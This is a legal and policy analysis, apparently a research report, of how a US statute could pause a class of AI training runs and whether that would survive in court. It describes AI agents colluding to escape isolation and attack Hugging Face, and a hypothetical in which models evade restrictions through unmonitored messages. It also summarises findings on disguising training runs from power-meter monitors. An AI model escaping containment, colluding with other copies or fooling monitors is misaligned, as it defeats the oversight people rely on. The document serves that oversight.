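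Without a lower limit on size, these definitions would cover a student who adjusts a small model. The draft treaty exempts training runs below 10²² operations. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to perform that many. An American statute aimed only at frontier models could set a much higher limit, such as California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

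### Permission first, or freedom until an order

Under a statute modelled on the investigational new drug application (IND), a developer would file a plan before a large training run and could start after 30 days unless the regulator objected. The regulator could later suspend that permission by order, and training without permission would be an offence in itself. The draft treaty is stricter. It bans runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires on-site American and Chinese inspectors to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ in writing.

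Congress could instead allow training by default and give an official the power to stop it, as the FRONTIER Act would. This would burden developers less in ordinary times. But to order a pause, the government would have to find out who was training the systems and justify interrupting lawful work. A duty to notify the regulator, with serious penalties, would identify the developers, but the government would still have to justify the interruption.

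Thirty days is a long wait for a developer that starts several reinforcement-learning runs a month. The developer could file once for each model and then report new methods or larger runs as amendments, without waiting again, as drug sponsors do when they change a trial.

The regulator may also be slow. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, favour requiring government approval to train models, publish their weights or offer hosted access, but warn that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. Congress could reduce this problem by writing the main duties into the statute, so that they apply before the agency finishes its rules.

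For a power meant to halt a class within days, filing in advance matters more than a veto over each plan.

### A register, incident reports and inspections

The register would have to show who belongs to a class, so each entry should give the location, the chips, the planned computation, the model the developer is starting from and the training methods. Methods are easy to leave out because existing laws are mostly based on the amount of computation. Developers also use different names for similar techniques, so the regulator would need standard descriptions to find all the relevant runs.

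Detailed filings would contain valuable secrets. Under the draft treaty, governments would have to report all the training code and data for a monitored run. Inspectors could examine them on site but could not remove storage devices. A regulator that held its own copies would be an obvious target for spies.

Incident reports would have to cover testing as well as public use, and include accidents whose cause is unknown at first. Perez writes that in the July attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another set up a message board, and 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face shut the attackers out but did not know who they were. Four days passed before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

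A 24-hour reporting deadline that started when OpenAI recognised the agents as its own would not have required a report during those four days. Victims therefore need somewhere to report attacks by unidentified AI systems, and developers need to keep logs that let them trace what their models did.

Perez wants regulators and independent evaluators to have an enforceable right to see the evidence. Without inspections, the regulator would depend on the developer's account of its own accident. Protected channels for whistleblowers would also help, and Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to setting them up now.

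### Evidence short of proof

A class-wide pause would usually come too late if the regulator first had to prove that a method was dangerous. Congress could set the threshold at an imminent catastrophe, as the FRONTIER Act does, or at an unreasonable risk, as drug law does. It could also let the regulator order a pause when a developer hasn't supplied enough information to judge the risk.

Lack of information is the easiest of these grounds to abuse. Nobody knows everything a half-trained model will be able to do, so a hostile official could always claim to know too little. The statute could limit this ground by requiring a specific warning sign, such as an incident or a failed test, and by making the regulator list the information it lacks.

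### Drawing the class

Officials could define a class of AI systems by several kinds of shared feature, and developers could avoid each of them:

| Shared feature | How officials would recognise it | How a developer could avoid it | How it could go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation above a threshold | Planned operations, chips and running time | Split one run into several, or train a small model on a large one's answers | Better algorithms need less computation |
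| A dangerous capability | Test results | Test late or badly | Models gain abilities that no test covers |
| A training method | Code, logs and filed descriptions | Alter the method slightly and rename it | Another method produces the same behaviour |
| A use, such as AI research | Records of who uses the model and for what | Describe the work as something else | The use becomes part of most ordinary work |

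A fixed computation threshold quickly becomes less useful. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations two years later with about a ninth as many. LawAI's *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* therefore recommend making thresholds quick and easy to update.

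The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it, and a change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Officials could exempt harmless models as computing gets cheaper, but they could not extend the law to smaller models that had become dangerous. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's governing council approved it.

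Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by capability, but accept that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training. Capability is a better basis for pausing the use of models that developers have already tested.

It makes sense to define the paused class by training method when the method seems to have caused the problem. This definition also covers advances that don't depend on more computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that if governments control only computing power, progress will continue through better data and algorithms. An order should describe what the method does, such as rewarding several copies of a model for a joint result, rather than just name it, because a developer can easily change the name.

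The draft treaty goes further and limits monitored runs to techniques on an approved list. This would stop developers from evading a ban by inventing a variation, but every new idea, including a safer way of training, would have to wait for approval.

Defining a class by more than one feature can keep it small. In 2003, the FDA halted a class of treatments that used both a retrovirus and blood stem cells. An AI regulator could pause a method only in training runs above a certain size, although a developer might then keep using it in smaller runs.

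### Acting against every developer at once

The statute also has to let the regulator infer a danger at one developer from events at another, as aviation law already does. In 2019, Perez notes, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded every Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence after two crashes. The grounding affected airlines that had never crashed one. The draft treaty would likewise let its technical body pause a "class of training runs" if monitoring showed worrying behaviour.

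An American regulator could publish one finding about the shared feature and send an order to every developer in the register on the same day. Each developer could then argue that its training run was different. If the statute did not let officials rely on the shared finding, they would need separate evidence against each company.

### Deadlines, appeals and favouritism

Pause orders would have to take effect immediately. 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 11 days, at the per-chip rate Scher and colleagues assume for 16 chips, so a developer with two weeks' notice might finish such a run before the order took effect.

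Rasser suggests a workable timetable for emergency orders. The regulator would have 72 hours to check a specific claim and could then impose a temporary restriction. The order would lapse unless the regulator obtained independent validation and issued a written decision within 30 days. The 72 hours would be enough only to check the claim, and Rasser expects the regulator to rely on what it already knew from earlier reviews of the model.

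The statute could borrow the FRONTIER Act's stated conditions for resuming training, its 14-day limit for answering a request to lift an order, and its renewable 90-day expiry. A developer could ask an official who had not worked on the order to review it, and then go to court, but training would stay suspended in the meantime unless a judge decided otherwise.

Automatic expiry protects developers from a regulator that never decides, but it could also end a justified pause because the agency was short of staff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's existing testing body, had roughly 30 staff when Rasser wrote in July 2026. Five companies could easily send it more material than its staff could read in a month.

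A class-wide order offers some protection against favouritism, because an official who wanted to punish one company would have to stop its competitors too. But the official could still define the class so that it covers only that company, or leaves out a favoured one. The statute should therefore require the regulator to publish how many registered runs share the feature that defines the class and to explain every exemption, with trade secrets removed.

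Rasser would also fund the agency from the federal budget instead of industry fees and give its leaders fixed, staggered terms. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to override a restriction. An override would help against a president who abused the power, but companies would also lobby Congress to override justified pauses.

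### Penalties

A training run that cost $500 million and lasted 100 days would cost $5 million a day. The maximum fine for a violation of California's SB 53, $1 million, would cost the developer about as much as five hours of training. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of $10 million a day would triple the daily cost of continuing, but a company that expected to earn billions from being first might still pay it.

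The statute would deter such a company better if it took away the benefit of disobeying. It could forbid anyone to use, sell or publish a model trained in breach of an order, or a later model derived from it.

Perez also proposes emergency orders to the companies that supply an AI system's infrastructure. A cloud provider that had to cut off a suspended run would have a role similar to a hospital's in a drug trial. These orders would not work against a developer that owned its data centres, so the statute would need personal penalties for managers who knowingly continued the run.

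### Checking that training has stopped

A developer can show that an entire data centre has stopped by disconnecting it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this as feasible within a year and suggests that inspectors could confirm the shutdown from the centre's power draw. But disconnecting the centre would also cut off customers and stop any unrelated work there. A regulator would usually want the chips to keep running existing models while one kind of training stopped.

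*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that a developer's declared work matches its description, and that the developer isn't doing other work in secret. The paper describes six possible sources of evidence. Whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence could be used soonest. The other three are security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and physical sensors such as power meters. Developers could probably get round these three until researchers have done much more work on them.

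*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping a transcript of each declared training run, with saved weights and everything else an inspector would need to repeat it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, so that inspectors can replay the declared work elsewhere and compare the results. The device would make it harder to smuggle out a secretly trained model, though it would not directly prevent the training.

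Power meters could help to find undeclared training runs. A large run alternates between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the data centre's power use rises and falls as it does. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of observations.

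They then tested eight ways of hiding a run, and only one worked well. An operator who varied the amount of work in each cycle to an extreme degree could escape notice in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the meter still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computation to produce an equally good model.

These figures come from simulated data centres, so readings from real ones may be harder to interpret. The meter can detect a regular cycle but not identify the training method, and a reinforcement-learning run that spends much of its time generating attempts might not show that cycle.

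Measurements on real hardware are encouraging but small in scale. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that one Nvidia chip drew during permitted work, then looked for departures from that pattern. The system detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day's recording, typically within three seconds. However, the tests used a tiny model, and an operator could defeat the system by secretly training while inspectors recorded the permitted work. Mixing about 90 seconds of training into 28 minutes of that recording completely hid one kind of disguised run.

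None of these sensors could enforce a pause on one training method while other training continued, because the permitted and forbidden runs might draw power similarly. Inspectors would have to read the code, replay parts of the transcript and talk to staff.

### Half-trained models and published weights

An order should normally require the developer to save its latest weights and logs, and forbid anyone to delete, copy or use them outside the investigation. Deleting the weights would destroy evidence and months of work, which would be hard to defend if the suspicion proved wrong. Someone could steal or secretly use the saved weights, so the order should also require secure storage. The draft treaty would let inspectors ask for copies of the weights at any stage of a monitored run.

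Agents may need time to stop safely. Perez warns that interrupting some tasks can do harm, for example if an agent is halfway through moving a company's records. A pause order could ban new tasks at once and allow a short, supervised wind-down of tasks already under way.

A pause order cannot recall published weights. Scher and colleagues propose limiting further training of existing models to 10²³ operations. A pause statute could set the same limit and require American hosting companies to stop offering a dangerous public model, but it would do far more good by preventing the model's publication.

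### Other countries

Congress could apply a pause to American companies wherever they train, so they couldn't avoid it by moving a run to a data centre abroad. It could not stop a foreign developer in the same way. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. On that estimate, a 60-day pause on one method would reduce the American lead, but a pause of several years would need other countries to join.

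Under the draft treaty, governments would have to agree to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities within 120 days. They would also have to update a register of the chips every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving any, and admit inspectors. The United States and China would each have a veto over the technical body's decisions, so either could block the other's attempt to extend a pause.

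Inspections on this scale would expose company and military secrets, and Baker and colleagues warn that they could concentrate power in whoever ran them. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

### Five developers and one training method

Suppose five developers use the same form of reinforcement learning, in which many copies of a model work together on long tasks and the training software rewards them for the joint result. Developer A's copies break out of their training environment and disable a hospital group's booking system for two days, but nobody dies. Developers B and C are halfway through similar runs, D is using a finished model internally, and E plans to publish its model's weights on day 20.

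On day 0, A discovers that its model caused the damage. An IND-style statute requires it to suspend the run, save the weights and logs, and report the incident within 24 hours. On day 1 the regulator puts A's run on hold by telephone, searches the register for the method and finds the other four developers. It asks them whether they have seen anything similar.

By day 3 the regulator still can't tell whether the method teaches models to get round restrictions or A built a leaky training environment. The FDA faced much the same doubt in 2003. The regulator orders all five to stop training with the method, and not to publish the resulting models or use them internally. Other training continues. Models already on sale can stay on sale, which is debatable because bad behavior learned in training could also appear in a released model.

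B and C move their chips to other work, so a power meter reveals little, and inspectors check their code and transcripts instead. On day 12, D sends evidence that the copies of its model could not exchange messages during training. The regulator, which has until day 26 to answer, lets D resume internal use under monitoring. E has published nothing by the end of day 20.

The full written decision is due on day 33. An independent evaluator has repeated A's training on a small scale, and the copies learned to evade restrictions only when they could send each other messages that nobody read. The regulator narrows the class to runs that allow unmonitored messages of this kind. B shows that it monitors all messages between its models and resumes on day 40, after losing 37 days without having done anything wrong. On day 60, A, C and E are still changing their training, and each has a list of what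 it must fix.

This version goes well partly because A reports honestly and the evaluator finds a clear answer. If the small experiment had shown nothing, the regulator would have had to choose on day 33 between renewing the pause on weak evidence and letting four runs continue.

Under current US law, A has no federal duty to report the incident. California requires a report within 15 days if the incident fits its definitions. The hospital group calls the FBI, and the June executive order directs the Attorney General to prioritize crimes in which people use AI to break into computers. Investigators could get a warrant for A's records, but a criminal investigation of A would not stop the other four.

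Officials have no register of AI developers' methods. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Defense Production Act lets the President obtain information by "regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", so if Congress renews that power, the government could ask each leading developer about its methods. The companies might answer or challenge the request in court.

In the first week, the Commerce Department could send all five developers letters like the one Anthropic received in June. Foreign customers and employees would lose access to the models, but American staff could continue the training. The White House could also ask for a voluntary pause. Suppose A and B agree, C refuses, and D promises to be careful. The President could approve an agreement that protects the willing companies from antitrust suits, but C would not have to sign it.

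On day 20, E publishes its weights. According to the Institute for Law & AI, export regulations generally don't cover software that anyone may freely download and share, so the Commerce Department has no easy way to keep the model from foreigners. By day 60, C has finished its run and is using the new model internally, and people in dozens of countries have copies of E's model.

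## Would such a statute survive in court?

A temporary pause on one kind of AI training would probably survive a constitutional challenge if Congress defined the class by what developers do and gave them a prompt hearing and access to a court. No court has ruled on such a law. The outcome of a free speech challenge is the hardest to predict, because judges have not settled whether training a model is a form of expression. Property rights are a bigger obstacle to a permanent ban than to a temporary pause.

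### Is training a model speech?

In the 1990s, the State Department told the mathematician Daniel Bernstein that he needed an export licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. He sued, and won in the Ninth Circuit in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). By then the Commerce Department had taken over the licensing, under the same export regulations it later used against Anthropic.

The judges held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, can be expression under the First Amendment. They also objected to the licensing process. Officials could refuse a licence if an export was inconsistent with national security and foreign policy interests, a limit the court called "little better than no constraint at all". Officials normally had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied once they referred an application to the President, and nobody could challenge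 a final refusal in court.

In his sceptical essay on an AI pause, Rinehart treats *Bernstein* as the benchmark for the idea that software is speech. That benchmark is shaky because the Ninth Circuit later withdrew the opinion on procedural grounds, as Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* points out. Rinehart also cites *Junger v. Daley*, in which another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. But that court told judges to consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

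Courts have often upheld rules about what software does. Mark and Scher list rulings that allowed a registration requirement for sellers of trading software, a prosecution for exporting software that simulates nuclear reactors, and restrictions on digital files for making guns. The judges disagreed about whether software was speech, but all of them found that the government had strong enough reasons to act.

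Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights, which nobody can read as a message. A training run uses the algorithms to produce the weights. The Scientific American article similarly distinguishes writing software for driverless cars, which may be expressive, from running it to steer a car, which is not. By that reasoning, publishing a training algorithm is speech, but running it in a data centre is not.

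Developers' best argument is that their choices during training are editorial decisions. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) compares selecting training data and setting a model's objectives to the editorial control that the Supreme Court recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice*. He adds that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, including a machine. Rinehart quotes John Villasenor of Brookings, who sees a "good (though untested) argument" for a right to train a large model on lawfully collected data.

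The legal scholar Salib replies that a generative model's outputs are not anyone's protected speech, which would leave lawmakers "significant, but not limitless" discretion over safety rules. Even if Barthold is right about outputs, a pause on one training method would leave existing models running and other methods available. According to TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* (2026), the laws Barthold expects to fail include bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI, which restrict what a model may say.

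### What a training permit would have to satisfy

If a judge decided that training was speech, the next issue would be whether the law depended on the content of that speech. A city may limit the volume of all outdoor concerts, but not just those playing one kind of music. A law that ignores content has to be substantially related to an important government interest, a test called intermediate scrutiny. A law that singles out certain content has to pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

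A compute threshold would apply regardless of what the model talked about, as would a pause on training runs that let copies of a model exchange unmonitored messages. Courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important government interests, so preventing a catastrophic cyberattack should easily qualify.

A rule based on test answers is riskier because the regulator has to examine the model's output, for example to find out whether it can explain how to make a biological weapon. Developers could also argue that safety requirements change a model's speech on other subjects. Researchers found that training models to write insecure code sometimes led them to produce malicious answers in unrelated conversations. Mark and Scher answer that the requirements are meant to prevent dangerous conduct, unlike the censorship that keeps the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 from discussing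 the Tiananmen Square protests. They still see a real chance that a court would apply strict scrutiny to mandatory text-based tests.

The government could win even then. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully, without requiring proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States. Mark and Scher conclude that a future harm can be a compelling reason, though they expect judges to find biological weapons more convincing than loss of control. They wrote in 2025, before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, and the government's lawyers could now cite that incident as an actual escape.

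A permit requirement raises a further problem, because courts distrust prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. Mark and Scher say that a licensing system for speech generally needs clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a rule that the government must justify a refusal. They think a content-neutral system could omit these safeguards, but Congress would be unwise to rely on that view.

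The 30-day default in drug law would help ensure prompt decisions. Letting officials refuse permission because a developer has supplied too little information would be harder to defend, since it puts the burden on the developer. This may be the part of an IND-style statute most vulnerable to a free speech challenge, and a developer could challenge a vague standard without first applying for a permit. Requiring a specific warning sign before officials could refuse would make this power easier to defend.

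A moratorium with no way to apply for permission could face a stricter test. Mark and Scher warn that, if the First Amendment protects AI development, a court might treat a moratorium as a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The government failed to show this in 1971, when it tried to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers. In 1979 a judge blocked a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

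Those cases were about publishing information, so they are a bigger obstacle to a ban on publishing research than to a ban on running a computation. A temporary pause could avoid the problem by leaving researchers free to write about the paused method. A permanent ban that also kept the research secret would have to meet the test from the Pentagon Papers case. These predictions are tentative, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), a revised version of the paper, comes with a note describing it as a starting point.

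### Can the government make developers report?

A class-wide pause depends on a register of training runs, and requiring developers to report their runs is compelled speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that state disclosure laws may violate the First Amendment. The first real test is California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued to block the law, comparing the information it must disclose to the recipe for Coca-Cola, while the law's supporters compare that information to an ingredients label.

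In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while xAI's case continued. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog by law professors, the judge thought the law probably regulated commercial speech lawfully, because the summaries help customers choose between models. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge criticizing xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI's appeal is the first constitutional challenge to a state AI transparency law to reach a federal appeals court, according to Swift (2026). *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later.

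The judge's reasoning doesn't fit a pause register exactly. Confidential filings to a regulator don't inform customers, so the government would need to justify them as a way to supervise a dangerous activity. But they also don't require a company to say anything to the public.

### Is there a right to train?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take life, liberty or property without due process of law. Courts have read this to protect some fundamental rights that the Constitution does not name, such as the right to marry. The Abigail Alliance, an organisation of terminally ill patients and their supporters, argued that these rights should include one for patients who had run out of approved treatments to buy experimental drugs that had passed only Phase 1 trials.

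In *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. Eschenbach* (2007), the full D.C. Circuit rejected the claim that terminally ill patients have a constitutional right to experimental drugs. The vote was eight to two, according to SCOTUSblog, and reversed a divided panel's 2006 decision. The majority asked whether such a right was "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition". The Alliance argued that until 1962 the government had left it to doctors to judge whether a drug worked. The court replied that these drugs had not been proven safe either, and that American governments had responded to dangerous drugs since a Virginia law of 1736. The dissenters thought the case was about a right to save one's own life.

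An AI company would have a weaker claim than those patients because its interest is mainly commercial. Courts uphold ordinary economic regulation if it has a rational connection to a legitimate purpose. The lack of a comparable history of regulating computation wouldn't create a fundamental right, though the company could cite it. *Abigail Alliance* is therefore a strong precedent against a general right to train, whether Congress imposes a pause or a ban. It doesn't resolve the free speech claim, which has a separate basis in the Constitution.

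### A hearing before or after the order

Even without a fundamental right to train, a developer may be entitled to a hearing before the regulator revokes its permit. To decide, courts weigh the developer's interest, the risk of a mistake and the burden that better procedures would put on the government. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether the driver might be liable.

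The government can act before holding a hearing when the public is in danger. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize diseased food before giving the owner a full hearing. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow the same for a dangerous AI model if the government has evidence of an impending emergency. The FRONTIER Act's 30-day limit for hearings would probably be short enough. In a class-wide pause, each developer would need a chance to contest both the evidence from the original incident and its own inclusion in the class.

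Congress can also limit the rights a permit gives. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Court held that a professor on a one-year contract had no right to a hearing when the university did not renew it. A developer whose permit covered a single model and explicitly allowed for a pause would have a weaker legal claim than one with an indefinite licence.

These hearing rules matter less for a permanent ban enacted by Congress, because legislators don't have to hear every affected company before passing a general rule.

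If an official defined a class so that it caught only one disliked company, that company could bring an equal protection claim. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from one homeowner, but only 15 feet from others, before connecting her to the water supply. The Court allowed her to sue even though she belonged to no particular group. A developer would have to show that the regulator had no rational basis for treating it differently, so publishing the reasons for each exemption would also help the government in court.

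### Would the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment also requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026), an article about laws that force AI companies to disclose secrets, explains how courts decide whether a regulation is a taking. A regulation that destroys all of a property's economic value can automatically count as one. Otherwise, courts consider how much value the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably expect when investing, and the character of the government's action.

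A 60-day pause on one training method would probably not be a taking. The developer would keep its data and saved weights, and could use its chips for other work. If it started the run after Congress passed the statute, it would also have known that a pause was possible. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Developers would have a better case if the regulator kept renewing the pause until a half-trained model was obsolete.

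The objection is much stronger against a permanent ban that requires companies to destroy existing models. According to Musser, trade secret law is often the only legal protection for model weights. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets are property, and destroying every copy of a model would remove all its value. The government could reply that it owes no compensation when it acts in an emergency, or that the automatic rule applies only to land, as one appeals judge has argued.

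Senator Sanders has also proposed that the government take half the stock of major AI companies, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) called "a pretty obvious case of confiscation". A pause is easier to defend because the government doesn't acquire anything.

The register itself could give companies grounds for a claim if officials published the secrets in it. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, an appeals court struck down an entire Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their formulas, because the law gave them no way to seek compensation. Musser recommends including an arbitration procedure, so that a company with a good claim is compensated and the rest of the law survives. Congress could also require officials to keep the filings confidential.

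### How precisely Congress has to write

Congress can let an agency fill in the details of a law if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court used that test in 1928 to uphold a President's power to set tariffs. A statute that let a regulator pause training methods posing an unreasonable risk of mass casualties would probably pass the test. Granting that power explicitly would also largely satisfy the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for powers of major economic and political significance. Free speech law may require more precision, since the standard in *Bernstein* failed even though it specified which interests officials should consider.

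Since the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges have decided for themselves what an unclear statute means. They may still find the agency's view persuasive if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent.

Suppose Congress regulated "frontier models" without defining them, and the agency decided that the term covered anything trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A judge could disagree with that interpretation. If Congress instead set the threshold at 10²⁶ and expressly told the agency to lower it when smaller models became equally dangerous, the agency's power would be clear. The judge would then ask whether the agency's evidence supported the new number, which is closer to the review of the FDA's science in the Vanda case. *Loper Bright* is therefore mainly a reason to draft the statute carefully, whether it provides for a pause or a ban.

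Delay could be a more serious problem for an agency that has to update thresholds. According to Mark and Scher, a major rule usually goes through up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days or more of public comment, and up to another 90 days of review. An agency can skip public comment for "good cause", but courts read this exception narrowly. One court accepted it for a 2003 aviation security rule, but another blocked the government's COVID-19 mask rule for transport partly because officials had misused the exception. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from most of these steps.

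A regulator could probably avoid a public comment process by sending each developer a separate order about its own training run, as the FDA does with sponsors. A published ban on a training method looks like a general rule, which normally requires public comment. The small number of frontier developers also helps, because the Paperwork Reduction Act can add more than 200 days before an agency may put the same questions to ten or more companies, but it wouldn't delay questions to five.

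### Could California stop a training run?

A halt under California law would face the same free speech and property objections, and a federal law could override it. Bullock doubts that existing federal regulations displace many state AI laws, so the greater threat is a new act of Congress, such as the FRONTIER Act.

Opponents could also argue that the halt interferes with interstate trade. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that state laws generally survive this objection unless they deliberately favour local businesses. A halt that applied to OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, would hardly favour them. But a law that exempted California's developers and burdened those elsewhere would probably fail.

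The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz relies on an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which forbids burdens on trade that are "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. In that case, Arizona had required growers to pack their cantaloupes in the state to protect the reputation of its produce. Bullock thinks judges would be reluctant to overrule a state's view of safety, and notes that the *Pike* court distinguished safety laws from the packing rule.

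However, Bullock was defending laws that mostly require companies to publish and report information. A halt would affect customers in every state, so the *Pike* argument against it would be stronger, particularly if it was permanent. California would also have a weaker case for stopping a training run in a Texas data centre than one in California.

The federal government can pressure states without winning in court. Bullock thinks the threat to withhold federal grants is the part of the December 2025 executive order most likely to affect state AI laws. More than $21 billion in broadband money may be at stake nationwide. Poorer states with large rural populations would find their share hard to give up, but California could probably afford to keep its law.
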